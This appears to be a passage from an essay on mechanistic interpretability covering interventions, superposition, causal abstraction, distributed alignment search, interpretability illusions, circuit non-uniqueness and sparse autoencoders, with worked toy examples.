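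Interventionism holds that causal relations are relations one could in principle use to change things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, older theories of this kind relied on the idea of a free human action, but the view is better stated with the more general idea of an intervention. In James Woodward's definition, as Eberhardt quotes it, x is a direct cause of z, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on x would change z while further interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed.

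The requirement to hold other variables fixed is hard to meet when features share neurons. An intervention is "fat-handed" if it changes something besides its target, and not just as a result of changing the target. For example, a gardener who dissolves fertiliser in water and pours it on one of two dry flower beds has added both water and fertiliser, so can't conclude that the fertiliser made the flowers grow. Switching off a neuron is often fat-handed too. In the rotated pair described earlier, each neuron carries both features. If only feature 1 is present, setting the first neuron to zero changes the recovered values from (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), which removes half of feature 1 and adds feature 2 at half strength.

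If the chosen variables include both the features and the neurons, nobody can change a feature while holding all the neurons fixed, because the feature's value is nothing over and above their activations. Philosophers have found the same problem in mechanisms, where one can't alter the whole without altering some of its parts. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* treats such interventions as fat-handed and denies that they reveal causation between a whole and its parts. For networks, the natural remedy is to describe the layer either by its neurons or by its features. When the layer is described by its features, an edit that changes a hundred neurons may count as a change to just one variable.

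### What independent directions allow

Whether such an edit is possible depends on the feature directions. If these are the columns of an m × d matrix W, then h = Wf. If the linear readouts are the rows of a matrix V, then the readings are Vh = VWf. The readings equal the feature values on every input exactly when VW is the identity matrix.

If the directions are linearly independent, such a V exists. Take two neurons and the directions w₁ = (2, 1) and w₂ = (1, 2). Both neurons carry both features, and the directions overlap heavily. The readouts v₁ = (2/3, −1/3) and v₂ = (−1/3, 2/3) nevertheless recover the two values exactly. When both features are on, h = (3, 3). Subtracting w₁ gives (1, 2), which changes both neurons, switches feature 1 off and leaves feature 2 at exactly 1. In general, one sets feature 1 to a value t by replacing h with

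h + (t − v₁·h) w₁

This reads the feature with one vector, v₁, and writes it with another, w₁. Adding v₁ instead of w₁ would raise feature 1 by 5/9 and lower feature 2 by 4/9, so a direction that detects a feature perfectly can be the wrong one to add.

Exact control over feature values therefore requires geometric isolation but not unit isolation. Causal isolation still depends on whether later layers read the features without interference.

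When there are more features (d) than dimensions (m), they cannot all be geometrically isolated. Isolating them all would require VW to equal the d × d identity matrix, which has rank d. But a product's rank cannot exceed that of either factor, so VW has rank at most m, whatever the readouts. The interference also has a minimum. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use the Welch bound, which implies that for directions of length 1, the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of different features is at least d²/m − d.

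A feature need not interfere with every other feature. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a hypothetical network that represents rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails in three dimensions. The three hand-game features lie in a plane, and the two coin features lie on a line perpendicular to it. No linear readout can isolate "rock" from "paper" and "scissors", because the three features share only two dimensions, but one can isolate the whole hand game from the coin toss.

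### Three directions at 120 degrees

For example, three features in a plane can have directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. The six ordered pairs have squared overlaps of 1/4 each, which total 3/2, the minimum the Welch bound allows. The readout for feature i is ReLU(wᵢ·h).

Adding w₁ to h is an attempt to switch on feature 1 alone. Its result depends on what is already active:

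| Already active | Readings before | Readings after adding w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| feature 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| feature 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| features 2 and 3 | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0, 0) |

When features 2 and 3 are inactive, the edit turns on feature 1 and nothing else. When only feature 2 is active, the edit turns feature 1 halfway on and halves feature 2's reading. When features 2 and 3 are both active, it turns them off and leaves feature 1 off, because the three directions add up to zero. Whether the edit is fat-handed therefore depends on the input. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, features 2 and 3 are both inactive on about 98% of inputs.

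The result also depends on how the network reads the features. Suppose the next layer outputs 1 whenever wᵢ·h exceeds 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The edit then gives the correct output, (1, 1, 0), when feature 2 is active. It fails only when features 2 and 3 are both active, which happens on about one input in ten thousand. Neither unit nor geometric isolation holds here. So we can't call an edit to a superposed feature isolated without specifying the inputs and the later computation.

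Training can also make a network's features interfere less. Miller and colleagues used a sparse dictionary, a learned list of 65,536 directions, a few of which add up to each activation vector. They fine-tuned the dictionary with a penalty on overlap between directions, inserted it halfway through Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it. When they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one tied to the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages of letters a year.

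In experiments with twelve features for first names, the penalty made interventions more isolated, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics did not significantly change. This is good evidence that this kind of performance does not require heavy overlap, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the training changed the network under study and the unpenalised dictionary had the most overlap.

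### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction turns definition by role into a procedure. The theory becomes a small causal model, such as a program with a few variables. Its inputs and outputs correspond to the terms Lewis assumed we already understand, and its intermediate variables to the new terms. An alignment map assigns each intermediate variable to the part of the activation space that should hold it. The small model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating first and making the matching intervention on the small model.

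Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true. The small model stores p in one variable, stores q in another, and then combines them. To test whether h₁ holds p, one performs an interchange intervention:

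1. Run the network on a base input, here (false, true), which gives h = (−0.34, 0.94).
2. Run it on a source input, here (true, true), and record h₁ = 0.60.
3. Run the base input again with h₁ set to 0.60, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the small model and compare the answers.

In the small model, the swap changes p to true, so the answer becomes "true". In the network, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer stays "false". The small model therefore fails under this alignment, although it agrees with the network on all four ordinary inputs.

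The failure comes from the alignment. The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate it back, swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the hidden values are (0.60, 1.28), which sum to 1.88 and give the correct answer, "true". Swapping rotated coordinates assumes only that the variables lie along perpendicular directions, a strict form of geometric isolation, whereas swapping whole neurons assumes unit isolation.

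The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps on which the network's output matches the small model's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the strategy "what-then-where" because researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for where the network implements it.

### Distributed alignment search

In the toy network, one can see the right rotation from the weights. For larger ones, Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions for each variable. For one variable, the swap is then

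h′ = R⁻¹(P₀ R h_base + P₁ R h_source)

where R is a rotation, P₁ picks out the coordinates assigned to the variable, and P₀ picks out the rest. Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's output after each swap matches the small model's answer as closely as possible. The network's own weights stay frozen.

Their main experiment used a task from developmental psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a three-layer ReLU network that solved the task perfectly, including for objects that had not appeared in training. They then asked whether it first works out whether each pair matches, as a person might, and compared this with two other small models that also solve the task. For a first layer of 16 neurons with eight dimensions per variable,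 the accuracies were as follows, where 0.50 is roughly chance:

| Intermediate variables in the small model | Learned rotation | Nearest match to whole neurons | Search over groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the examples that trained the alignment. The top row clearly shows a computation that appears along shared directions and not in groups of neurons. The lower score of 0.90 probably comes from an imperfect search and not from the network, because an alignment that works for both pairs should also work for the left pair alone.

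The team also checked whether the subspace for "the left pair matches" just stored the objects themselves. They trained a second rotation to find the first object's identity within that subspace, and it scored 0.51. The subspace seems to encode whether the objects match without encoding which objects they are.

A second experiment had a different result. The language model BERT, fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence follows from another, had a subspace that played the role of "this word entails that one" with an accuracy of 1.00. But a further rotation split the subspace almost perfectly into a record of each word. The subspace therefore held a pair of word records, from which later layers could compute the relation. Finding a subspace that plays a causal role doesn't tell us what the subspace consists of.

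Distributed alignment search needs separate subspaces only for the variables in the small model, so it can work on a layer that holds far more features than dimensions. But it requires those subspaces to be perpendicular, even though linear independence would be enough. The earlier directions w₁ = (2, 1) and w₂ = (1, 2) are linearly independent but not perpendicular. If both features are off in the base input and on in the source input, copying feature 1 from source to base should produce w₁. A swap along the line of w₁ instead copies the whole component of the source activation (3, 3) on that line, which is 1.8 times w₁. The extra 0.8 comes from feature 2.

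A swap can also distort features that the small model leaves out. In the 120-degree code, suppose feature 2 is active in the base input and feature 1 in the source. A swap along w₁ gives readings of (1, 1/4, 0). Feature 1's reading now matches the source, but feature 2's has fallen from 1 to 1/4. A test that scores only an answer that depends on feature 1 will not detect this change.

Later versions relax parts of this. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns how many dimensions each variable needs instead of requiring a manual search. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) formulates the method for any invertible alignment map, with an extra subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. An invertible linear map that isn't a rotation would fix the error of 0.8, because it can read along v₁ and write along w₁. The rotation-based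 form is still used in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which learns a small set of perpendicular directions in Meta's Llama to study how the model reasons about cyclic concepts.

### When a network implements a computation

If we may recode a network before looking for a program in it, there should be some limit on the recoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a general account in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A translation recodes the network's variables one-to-one, so it loses no information. A constructive abstraction then groups the new variables and ignores some differences between their values. Under their principle, "No Computation without Abstraction", a system implements a computation only if the computation can be derived from the system by a translation followed by a constructive abstraction.

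The account also explains how an internal variable gets its content. Suppose a variable B₂ is true when the second pair of objects matches. It carries information about the match, and the program uses that information. If we set B₂ to false when the objects do match, the program goes wrong in the way we would expect from a mistake about the match. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that whatever occupies this role in a network inherits the content. Where the network needs a translation, the occupant may be less concrete than a set of neurons, and it may be easiest to describe by the operation that puts the network into the relevant state.

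Earlier theory lacked such operations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that ordinary interventions replace a variable's whole mechanism, so overwriting a neuron discards everything it carried. Such interventions therefore can't isolate a quantity spread over overlapping sets of neurons. The paper proposes the "interventional", which turns an old mechanism into a new one and can keep part of the old one. The formula h + (t − v₁·h) w₁ is an example. It also singles out sets of interventionals that behave like overwriting separate variables. In these sets, setting a variable again replaces its earlier setting, and different variables can be set in any order with the same result.

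Linearly independent features pass this test, since setting one never changes the reading of another. The 120-degree features fail it. Suppose h starts at 0 and each wᵢ is used both to read and to write feature i. Setting feature 1 to 1 gives h = w₁, where feature 2 reads −1/2. Setting feature 2 to 1 then requires adding 1.5w₂, which lowers feature 1 to 1/4. In the opposite order, feature 1 ends at 1 and feature 2 at 1/4.

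Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, describe the same difference in general terms. If two concepts lie on perpendicular axes of a plane, their joint settings match the points of the plane one-to-one, even when the axes are rotated. With three concepts in the plane, different joint settings can correspond to the same point. Englberger and Dhami loosen the definition of a causal model to cover such cases, but interventions on single concepts then no longer combine freely.

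The account may allow too many translations. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the matching task with two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. Nothing in the circuit uses D₁. Yet "D₁ equals D₂" is true exactly when the second pair matches, so a one-to-one recoding turns D₁ and D₂ into the two variables of the step-by-step program. The account as stated doesn't rule out that the circuit implements the program, though many people would say it doesn't. With no limit on translations, a suitable one exists for almost any algorithm and any large enough network that does the same task. *Parasite Features* (2026) studies abstractions that run through spurious pathways.

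They reply that the right limit depends on what one wants to explain. For a single, fully specified behaviour, they are inclined to accept that translation plus abstraction is enough, because it identifies ways to control the behaviour. Usually, though, we want to know what a network will do with new inputs. A network that really works out whether each pair matches should still succeed when arrows replace the objects, provided that it maps the arrows onto the same internal variables. They cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help to predict how language models respond to new variants of a task. Joshi and colleagues are stricter about the evidence. In their view, a successful intervention shows that changing this part of the network changes behaviour under the tested conditions, but does not establish that the part is the mechanism or that the result will hold under other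 conditions.

Predicting new behaviour is a good reason to prefer linear maps, but superposition is a reason to allow nonlinear ones. In the 120-degree code with features that are either on or off, a nonlinear map can read all three correctly whenever at most two are active, but by the rank argument no linear map can. A researcher with more features than dimensions must therefore accept some error from a linear map or use a nonlinear one. The more freedom the map has, the harder it is to tell whether the network or the map is performing a computation.

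## When the wrong candidate passes the causal test

Under Lewis's way of defining terms, a theory's terms can name things that only nearly fit the theory, but they name nothing if two lists of things fit it equally well. A successful intervention on a neural network therefore supports a candidate only if the wrong candidates would have failed the same test. In practice, wrong candidates often pass. A swap can succeed along a direction the network never uses, and a flexible enough alignment map can match an algorithm to a network that cannot do the task. Even under strict criteria, thousands of explanations of one small network can all pass.

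### A patch through a silent unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny linear network in which a wrong direction passes perfectly. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and adds them up with fixed weights:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network copies its input x to its output through h₃. The value h₁ also equals x, but its output weight is 0, so changing it does not affect the output. The value h₂ is 0 on every input, although changing it would strongly affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant.

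Now we do an interchange intervention (also called a patch) along the direction (1, 1, 0), with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the source. They differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0). Adding that to the base gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

This is the output for an input of 5, and the same happens for any two inputs. Patching h₁ alone has no effect because nothing downstream uses it, and patching h₂ alone has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. Patching the diagonal works because h₁ differs between the inputs and h₂ can change the output, so the patch turns the difference in h₁ into a change in h₂. The diagonal and h₃, which actually carries the signal, both score 100% on interchange intervention accuracy.

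Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) record which of the two name positions to ignore, and that later heads use that information. One MLP layer between them seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for name position in this MLP layer, and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much patching along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model, on average, came to prefer the wrong name.

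| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the layer's output weights send to zero. These weights send at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions to zero, so the disconnected part can be large. (Nothing in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so for the residual-stream direction, the part removed was the one that the three main name-copying heads ignore.) Replacing the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, whereas it should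 have shifted the answer if the MLP carried the name position.

Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. Such directions therefore don't depend on anything the MLP has learned. They expect these directions in any MLP that lies between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that reads it.

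Their experiments on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL had a similar result. They found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of those directions. They also showed that such patches are nearly equivalent to the weight edits researchers use to change single facts, which would explain why these edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. The near-equivalence also adds to the doubt about whether these edits remove the old record of a fact, since they may only open a new path around it.

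### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". The group includes the developers of distributed alignment search.

They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because the direction everyone accepts also fails it. In the toy network, (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. Patching with only (0, 0.4, 0.2) changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so it keeps 20% of the effect. The same calculation for the supposedly illusory (1, 1, 0) keeps 40%. Rescaling what remains to length 1 turns both directions into the same vector, and patching along it changes the output completely. So in this network the test cannot identify the wrong direction, with or without rescaling.

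They also point out that the toy network has more than one correct description. After a 45-degree rotation of the first two coordinates, it computes x − x + x. Two of these terms cancel when nothing is patched, but patching along (1, 1, 0) changes only one of them, giving x′ − x + x = x′ for a source input x′. On this reading, the patched direction is a real part of a distributed representation. Makelov and colleagues had noticed this description but thought it unlikely for real models. Strong features that cancel almost exactly are probably rare, and it would be odd if every MLP between two communicating components contained a pair of them.

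In GPT-2, the patch flips 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as having found nothing. They note that a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a circuit often has several components that carry the same signal, and that three components this strong would flip the answer. On factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that the search trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the matching algorithm is just "return the source's answer", which fits any model that returns answers.

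The two groups agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. Wu and colleagues also scored about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream when they searched for name position. The groups still disagree about whether a direction that is inactive on every ordinary input, or a pair of directions that always cancel each other, belongs in an explanation of the network. Such directions may belong there if the goal is only to control the output, but the patch is very weak evidence that the network uses them in ordinary operation.

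The two toy directions also differ in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The output depends only on h₂ and h₃. After a patch along (0, 0, 1), these are 0 and 5, as in an ordinary run on the input 5. After a patch along (1, 1, 0), they are 2 and 1, which no input produces. Both patches create a hidden vector that never occurs naturally, but this departure affects the later computation only for the patch along (1, 1, 0). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* makes a similar distinction between harmless and pernicious departures from the ordinary range. It uses the term "hidden pathway" for anything that is inactive on ordinary inputs but influences behaviour under an intervention.

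Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how readily trained searches exploit such pathways by planting some in pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. On a task about gender, 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successes ran mainly through the planted pathways. A detector distinguished these successes from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), provided that the pathway pushed single neurons outside their usual range. Because the pathways were planted, the experiment shows that the search will use such a pathway if it is there, but doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary models.

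Such a detector would probably miss the cases in *Parasite Features*, where the patch borrows a direction that is active on ordinary inputs. Suppose a layer stores gender as −2 or 2 in a neuron that nothing reads, and grammatical number as −1 (singular) or 1 (plural) along a direction that later layers use to choose between "is" and "are". "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1). Replacing the diagonal component of "the man" with that of "the woman" gives (0, 1), and the model writes "are". Gender now appears to control the verb, although the model never connects the two, and the later layers receive an ordinary value for number. The mistake can be caught here because the model doesn't normally write "the woman are", but other cases may be less obvious. The paper reports parasite features in pretrained models on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps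 only slightly more flexible than rotations.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

A diagonal line is about the simplest alignment map there is. With no limit on the map, the causal test stops excluding anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that does the task, given a suitable invertible map for each layer. Their theorem concerns interventions that copy values from runs on real inputs, as interchange interventions do. It makes five assumptions:

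- There are at most countably many inputs, which is true of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activation vector at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

In a single layer, such a map recodes the activation vector into two blocks, one for the algorithm's variable and one for everything else. If every input has its own activation vector, the map can give every input its own value in both blocks. After a swap, the two blocks together identify the source and base inputs, and no ordinary input produces that combination. The map can therefore translate it back into any activation vector that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. In effect, the map implements the algorithm as a lookup table, and the network only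 has to give each input a distinct activation vector.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random real-valued weights almost surely map distinct inputs to distinct activations. The assumption that every output is reachable can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

A lookup table might exist but be impossible to learn, so they also trained flexible maps. They used the same kind of name task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the two names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task, because a model with random weights cannot. The algorithm could also be matched to the two smallest models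 after full training, even though they never learned the task. On the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects, the most complex maps scored over 80% on random networks.

This worry about computation predates neural-network interpretability. As Geiger and colleagues recount, early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states. Triviality arguments convinced many philosophers that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system to have separate parts whose causal relations match those in the computation. Allowing any one-to-one recoding of an entire layer weakens that requirement, because the "parts" can then be defined arbitrarily. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement between two models under matching interventions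 does not establish where in the network each variable is represented.

The natural response is to restrict the map, and nearly all researchers restrict it to linear functions. They usually justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information in linear subspaces. But researchers would also like to test that hypothesis, and a method that assumes the hypothesis is true can't test it very well.

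A better reason, in my view, is that each layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so the next layer can directly use any value that a linear map can extract. If extracting a value takes an eight-layer map, the map may well be computing something that the network has not yet computed. This supports simple maps more than strictly linear ones. For example, separating the two features in the code h = f₁ − f₂ requires a ReLU, which the network's next layer has.

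The Pythia experiments give linear maps some empirical support. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly from the start, whereas the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they cannot formally justify the intuition. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even linear maps may learn part of the task themselves.

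### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

Restricting the map still doesn't guarantee a single answer. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) allowed no recoding and used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

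One search started from the network. It tested every subnetwork and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own, which researchers call circuits. It then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 complete readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. The other search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that pass every interchange intervention. It found 159 minimal ways of placing the algorithms in the network, with perfect placements for both.

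Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exclude trivial relabelling, such as swapping 0 and 1 throughout, but they mix several kinds of disagreement. The paper's list of all 24 readings of a single circuit in another XOR network shows this.

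Some of these readings describe the same neuron more or less coarsely. For example, one neuron's activation falls as more of its inputs are on. It computes "not both" if the cut-off separates "both on" from the other cases, and "neither" if the cut-off separates "neither on" from the rest. Both readings are true of the neuron, and they differ only on which distinction the later neurons use.

Other readings compete with each other. Call the "not both" neuron P, and let Q be another neuron that computes "neither". The listing allows a neuron in the next layer to compute either "P or Q" or just "P". These two readings agree on every input, because two inputs that are both off are also not both on, so Q is never true without P. An experimenter could decide between the readings with a single intervention that sets P to false and Q to true. However, that combination never occurs naturally, so the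 intervention might activate something the network never uses. Causal tests restricted to the ordinary range therefore can't separate such readings, and going outside that range could lead an experimenter to credit a silent direction.

Competing accounts are harmless when they predict the same result for every intervention. For example, swapping the labels 0 and 1, or reversing both a feature direction and the sign of its value, changes nothing measurable. In the slightly different case of redundant circuits, two circuits can each do a task alone. Accounts of the two circuits conflict only if someone calls one of them *the* mechanism and predicts that breaking it will stop the behaviour.

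Work on language models has found both redundancy and more serious disagreement between circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differ in structure but do the same job, so a search may return any of them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap, and attributes this to superposition. There are so many possible sets of connections that the contributions of some add up to nearly the same total, and a small difference in the total doesn't change a clear decision. The proof shows that such circuits exist but not how many a given task has.

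Sometimes a task has several circuits because the model uses several mechanisms for it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of the same task can overlap little and perform poorly on each other's examples. A single circuit found on a mixture of the variants may be faithful and still combine different mechanisms.

The problem is less severe in pretrained models than in the XOR network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that an experimenter would report as responsible for an answer, in models from three families, and tested every subset of them. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. However, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their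 activations with those from other inputs.

### What each remedy catches

**Held-out tests** are the best check on a flexible map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, as expected of a lookup table. It did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so the held-out cases must differ in the right way. But such tests do little to detect silent directions. Makelov and colleagues tested their patches on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and the patches still worked. No new input will separate rival readings such as "P" and "P or Q", so deciding between them requires holding out a kind of intervention.

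Limits on the map rule out lookup tables but not silent directions or parasite features, because both can occur along a single linear direction. Choosing where to search helps more with these. Makelov and colleagues recommend the residual stream, because everything computed earlier at a given word has to pass through it, while an MLP is easier to bypass.

Simplicity is more useful for comparing maps than for comparing circuits. In Pythia, maps with one or two nonlinear layers came to fit perfectly during training, whereas an eight-layer map did so from the start. That difference is informative about the model, although nobody has a principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. Running the same map on a randomly initialised copy of the model shows how much of the score comes from the map alone. In the XOR experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the candidates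 to one, and it would be strange to reject a quite different explanation because it has one more node.

Testing several behaviours reduces the number of possible explanations. When the small networks had to compute several logic gates at once, the number fell significantly up to four gates, but further changes were not significant. Such tests would also catch the parasite feature in the example above. A real gender feature should change "he" to "she" in addition to any effect on the verb, whereas a neuron that nothing reads would not change the pronoun. In larger models, the results depend on the chosen units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits across five language models. Circuits made of whole components used much the same MLP blocks for every task, so they were consistent across examples but not specific to a task, while circuits made of single neurons were task-specific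 but varied from example to example.

The remaining proposal is to account for the whole layer, including the parts an explanation leaves out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* recommends this, and Wu and colleagues make a similar suggestion for the toy network. In a full account using the original coordinates, h₃ carries the input, h₁ has no effect, and h₂ is always zero but would count double if it were not. In the rotated coordinates, there are three copies of the input, two of which always cancel. Both accounts predict the same output for every possible intervention, so the choice between them is as harmless as a relabelling. The problem came from the partial claim that the direction (1, 1, 0) holds the input. A full account of a language model's layer would need a list of everything the layer represents.

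## Listing features with sparse dictionaries, and reading activations without a list

Researchers usually try to list a network's features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns a set of directions, called a sparse dictionary, and rebuilds each of a layer's activation vectors from a few of them. The method assumes the additive model and sparse features. If both assumptions hold, the dictionary that rebuilds the activations using the fewest directions at a time might consist of the network's own feature directions.

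### From one vector to a sparse list

The encoder multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix E, adds a bias b and applies a ReLU:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

The result z is a list of n numbers, most of them zero, where n is often 16 to 64 times the number of dimensions. The decoder adds up n learned directions of length 1, each scaled by its number, plus a constant vector c:

ĥ = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + z_n u_n + c

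Many papers call each number with its direction a feature, but "entry" avoids confusing it with the network's own features. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to make this loss small over millions of activation vectors:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active entry in proportion to its value.

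For example, suppose that three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, that training has found all three directions, and that the rows of E are the same directions, with b and c at zero. If only feature 1 is active, h = w₁ and its inner products with the three directions are (1, −1/2, −1/2). The ReLU turns these into (1, 0, 0), so the two coordinates of h become a list of three numbers that correctly marks only feature 1 as active, and the decoder returns w₁. If features 2 and 3 are both active, the list is (0, 1/2, 1/2), and the decoder rebuilds only half of h.

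The penalty also shrinks the values it doesn't set to zero. If one feature is active with value 1 and its estimated value is z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. A variant called Top-K avoids this shrinkage by keeping the k largest values on each input and setting the rest to zero.

The loss has no term for meaning, so someone has to label the entries afterwards, usually by looking for what the inputs that most activate an entry have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that labels are usually scored by how well they predict an entry's activity on new text. A label can score well by naming something that merely correlates with what the entry does.

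### What the recovery theorems require

Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a sparse list of values from a small number of measurements. Shi and colleagues collect its guarantees, which mostly assume that the directions are already known. Suppose that at most k of d features are active. A decoder that searches for a sparse list consistent with h can recover every such list exactly if the layer has at least some constant times k log(d/k) dimensions. This guarantee requires the directions to satisfy restricted isometry, which roughly means that any small group of them is close to perpendicular. A single linear map needs nearly k² dimensions to read every such list to a fixed accuracy. With 100 active features out of 100,000, the decoder needs about 700 dimensions and the linear map about 10,000, ignoring constants and, for the linear map, logarithmic factors.

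A sparse autoencoder's encoder is one linear map followed by a ReLU. It doesn't search, so the better guarantee doesn't automatically cover it.

A sparse autoencoder also has the harder problem of finding the directions. Identifiability theory is the study of when the data determine them, apart from their order and scale. Shi and colleagues report one positive result for this setting, by Chen and others, who proved that a variant of the sparse autoencoder recovers the features if the activations come from a particular random process. Cui and others derived exact optimal solutions in some cases and found that these match the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. Tang and others, who also cover transcoders, showed that the training objective can fail to single out the true directions.

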